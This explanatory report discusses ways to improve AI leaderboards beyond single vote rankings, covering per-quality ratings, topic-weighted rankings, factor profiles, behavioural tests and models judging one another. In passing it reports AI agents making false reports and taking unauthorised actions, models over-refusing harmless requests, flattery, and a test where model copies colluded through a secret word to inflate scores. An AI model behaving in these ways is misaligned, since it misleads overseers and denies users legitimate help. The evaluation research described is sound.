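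Economists developed these checks for human respondents, so they should suit Arena's voters at least as well as they suit models. A researcher could take a good answer about medicines, delete a necessary warning, and ask people to compare each version with the same competing answer. The version without the warning should win less often. Similarly, a legal answer should not win more votes after the researcher adds an invented court ruling. In both cases, the researcher knows which version is worse without knowing how good either one is.

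Other checks from the same framework test whether the voting format affects the results. Researchers could ask some people to choose between answers and others to rate them. They could also tell half the voters that they will have to act on the answer they pick. If that half voted differently from the rest, ordinary votes would be a poor guide to what people want when they have to act on an answer.

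### Five possible designs

| Design | What it could recover | Main cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate rating for each quality | Trade-offs that one vote hides | More of each rater's time | About 17% of HUMAINE's decisive votes contained such a trade-off |
| Rankings for particular prompts or priorities | Strengths on the user's own tasks | Many votes per topic, or a model to predict them | Choosing a model for each prompt beat every single model on Arena |
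| Factor profiles from a few tasks | A rough outline of a model's abilities | 12 tests instead of 44 | Fairly accurate predictions for 20 models |
| Votes alongside behavioural tests | Failures that voters cannot see | Thousands of checked sessions per model | Agent tests have found false reports and unauthorised actions |
| Models judging one another | Rankings on a named value | Five model calls per comparison | Agreement with seven people and with a science exam |

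These designs can be combined. A leaderboard could, for example, let users choose the prompts and show test results beside the votes.

### Can raters judge one quality at a time?

Asking raters to score each quality separately is the simplest change, but they may just repeat their overall opinion. This happened in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), where people compared two kinds of explanation from a system that detects fake reviews. Their ratings of satisfaction, trust and understandability overlapped so much that they failed the standard tests of whether they measured separate qualities.

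Trained raters may be better at judging qualities separately. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured the halo effect in essay marking as the correlation that remained between different marks after a statistical adjustment for each essay's quality and each rater's severity. For one set of essays, the figure for trained human raters was between 0.00 and 0.07, which is almost no halo. But the figures depend heavily on how the adjustment is made. Across two sets of essays, the human figures ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers analysed the human raters alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when they included AI judges in the same analysis. Comparisons of how well different raters separate qualities therefore need to use the same adjustment for all of them.

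A leaderboard could avoid part of the problem by giving each rater only one quality to judge. It could also tell raters to ignore correctness where software can test it better. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), six people compared answers to coding questions from the point of view of a user described to them. They judged seven qualities, including clarity and tone, and were told to ignore correctness. With only 72 completed tasks, the study is too small to show whether people can judge seven qualities separately.

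*JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares detailed marking schemes with direct choices in legal work, warns that widely varying total marks don't necessarily separate good answers from bad ones. In the direct choices, about 66% of the annotators' above-chance preference for better answers was associated with length. The better answers were also longer, as careful legal answers often are, so some of that preference was probably for substance.

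### Rankings for one user's priorities

A designer can also keep the ordinary vote and change which votes count. Jung and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 400 narrow topics and built an interface in which users choose and weight the topics they care about. Model rankings for home maintenance correlated at over 0.93 with the overall ranking, but those for data processing correlated at only 0.60. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

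Ranking models on a rare topic requires a lot of votes overall. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimated that a stable ranking for SQL, a database language, would require 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL prompts. These made up 0.6% of Arena's prompts, so the site would have needed up to about a million votes in total. Arena's main text leaderboard has since passed 5 million votes, which would include about 30,000 on SQL at the same rate, but narrower topics and new models still have too few.

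*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* instead proposes training a model to read a prompt and predict a Bradley–Terry score for every chatbot on that prompt. The researchers used these predictions to send each Arena prompt to a suitable chatbot. In January 2025 this system took first place, 25 points ahead of the previous leader. This is good evidence that scores for individual prompts contain information that one overall score loses.

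But changing the prompts doesn't change what voters notice. Jung and colleagues examined mathematics questions where two AI graders agreed that only one of the two answers was correct. Voters chose the correct answer 74% of the time. Someone who gives mathematics the highest weight would still get a ranking based partly on wrong answers that people liked. A direct test of correctness would be better for such questions.

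A more basic objection is that choosing the weights requires value judgments. Suppose model A scores 80 for helpfulness and 60 for honesty, while model B scores 65 and 85. A comes first only if helpfulness has more than 62.5% of the weight, and no statistical method can determine whether it should. A single Arena score also depends on weights, which visitors set implicitly through the prompts they type and the answers they pick. A publisher could report the 62.5% threshold so readers can see which priorities would put each model first.

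Users can also choose poor weights, and Jung and colleagues warn that these may reflect narrow goals or their organisation's biases. In a trial with ten practitioners, some were careful; one ignored a model's 100% win rate in a mathematics category because it came from too few votes. But a company that has already chosen a supplier could adjust the weights until that supplier came first.

### Profiles from a few tasks

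In the eight-factor study, Maimon and colleagues also show how to profile a new model without running all 44 tasks. They run it on the 12 tasks whose scores overlap most with those of other tasks, find the eight factor scores that best reproduce those 12 results, and use the factor scores to predict the other 32.

Testing this by leaving out 20 models one at a time gave an average squared error of 0.095. If that error is on the standardised scale used in the factor analysis, a typical prediction missed by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is accurate enough for a rough comparison, but not for telling apart models with similar scores.

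Estimating eight numbers from 12 results leaves little room to average out noise. The method is also weakest where a model is unusual, because it chooses tasks that overlap with others, and a fault that affects only one task can't show up in the overlap. None of the 44 tasks tests whether an agent stays within its permissions, so no profile built from them can include that.

The profile may also partly reflect a model's size. In Kearns's thesis, a method that treated size separately predicted unfamiliar benchmarks better than one that built its ability scores from principal components.

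### Votes alongside behavioural tests

Behavioural tests can cover what voters cannot see, and Arena now publishes its Alignment Index as well as its vote rankings.

Averaging the two kinds of score would be a mistake. Suppose model A wins 50% of its votes and completes 99% of its sessions without an unauthorised action, while model B scores 53% and 98%. B has the higher average, 75.5 to 74.5, although it takes unauthorised actions in twice as many sessions. Showing the two scores side by side keeps this difference visible. Alternatively, a publisher could set a maximum failure rate and rank only the models that stay below it. Choosing the maximum would also be a value judgement, but a model that exceeded it could not compensate by winning more votes.

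Desai and colleagues found that models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to be bad at answering harmless requests that looked harmful, so a leaderboard should publish both scores.

### Models that judge one another

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) ranks models on a value that the user names, such as kindness. The user supplies a list of criteria, and two models answer the same question without seeing the criteria. A third model reads the criteria, comments on each answer and picks one or calls a tie. It judges every pair in both orders, and if the two verdicts conflict, the result counts as a tie.

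Chang and colleagues then fit a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which each judge has its own view of what the criteria mean. From this they calculate how much judge i trusts model j, written T_ij, with each judge's trust adding up to 1. A model's final score is

t_j = sum over all judges i of (t_i × T_ij)

so a judge's opinion counts for more if its own score is higher. Here is an invented example with three models:

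| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

A computer starts with equal scores and applies the formula repeatedly until they settle at 0.38 for A, 0.33 for B and 0.29 for C. A plain average would give C 0.30. C's high rating of itself counts for a little less under the formula because the other two rate it lower.

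The weighting assumes that kinder models are better judges of kindness. Chang and colleagues think this is likely, but doubt that plain-speaking models are better judges of plain speech. The assumption is risky for honesty, because a model that flatters users may also mistake other models' flattery for kindness or tact.

The researchers compared the models' judgements of kindness with those of seven people, including some of the paper's authors. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. But the average for people includes each person's distance from themselves, which is zero. Without those zeros it rises to about 0.37, so the models were closer to the people than the people were to one another. Seven people are too few to represent the public, and part of the distance between them is noise, since each judged only about 50 scenarios.

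As a second check, 15 models judged one another's answers to graduate science questions without an answer key. The resulting ranking differed from the ranking by accuracy by only 12 swaps of neighbouring models, out of a maximum of 105. Consensus evidently works when better models tend to agree on the truth. It could fail when models judge manners, because models from different companies share habits and might all reward the same one.

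Asking models to rate themselves would be cheaper but misleading. Grok 4 gave itself full marks for kindness but came sixth of eight in the judged ranking, while Claude 4 Sonnet gave itself the lowest marks and came third. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also found that models' descriptions of themselves differed from their behaviour, with human ratings as its main check.

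A model's instructions also affect the result. When Chang and colleagues gave five models five different personas, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in kindness scores and the choice of model for 21%. A ranking of models under their default instructions may therefore not apply to a product that gives them different ones.

The method can resist some cheating. Chang and colleagues told some copies of a model to use a secret word and to favour any answer containing it. These copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, but the scores of the three participants without the instruction hardly changed relative to one another. The researchers expect that copies that followed the instruction more reliably would dominate the ranking once they were a majority.

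Each comparison requires two answers, two comments and one verdict. In slides for a 2026 conference, Chang and colleagues propose a less laborious version in which doubling the number of models would multiply the work by four instead of eight. Neither version would find rare failures, because both measure average behaviour.

### More scores, more chances to boast

A developer that gets five scores can advertise the best one. If 20 equally good models compete on one score, each has a 5% chance of coming first. With five unrelated scores, a model's chance of coming first on at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

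Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, correlates more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A company can therefore present an improvement in reasoning as a reduction in bias, perhaps without realising it.

A leaderboard can limit selective reporting by fixing its list of scores in advance and always publishing them together. Developers could still quote only one score, but readers could easily look up the rest. Using a single score doesn't prevent selective reporting either, as Meta's announcement of Llama 4 Maverick showed.

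### How researchers use leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about how they choose models. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues. All eight preferred rankings based on human votes to fixed benchmarks, partly because real users write the prompts. Seven wanted leaderboards to show what each model costs to use, five wanted scores for separate tasks, and four wanted to know who the voters are.

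Only three of the eight participants described using leaderboards to filter models. Five had known little or nothing about these leaderboards before the study, and one said they had never checked a ranking. The paradox in the title, that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still used them as a rough guide, for example to shorten a list of candidates, therefore overstates how much they used them. The interviewers also showed participants examples of both types of leaderboard, so some participants' preference for human votes may have been a first impression.

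Eight people, most of them doctoral students, can suggest what a better leaderboard should include but can't show that it would help. Sadeghi and colleagues propose controlled experiments to test whether it would. One such experiment could give some researchers a single ranking of candidate models and others a set of separate scores for the same models, then check which group's chosen models worked better in their own projects.
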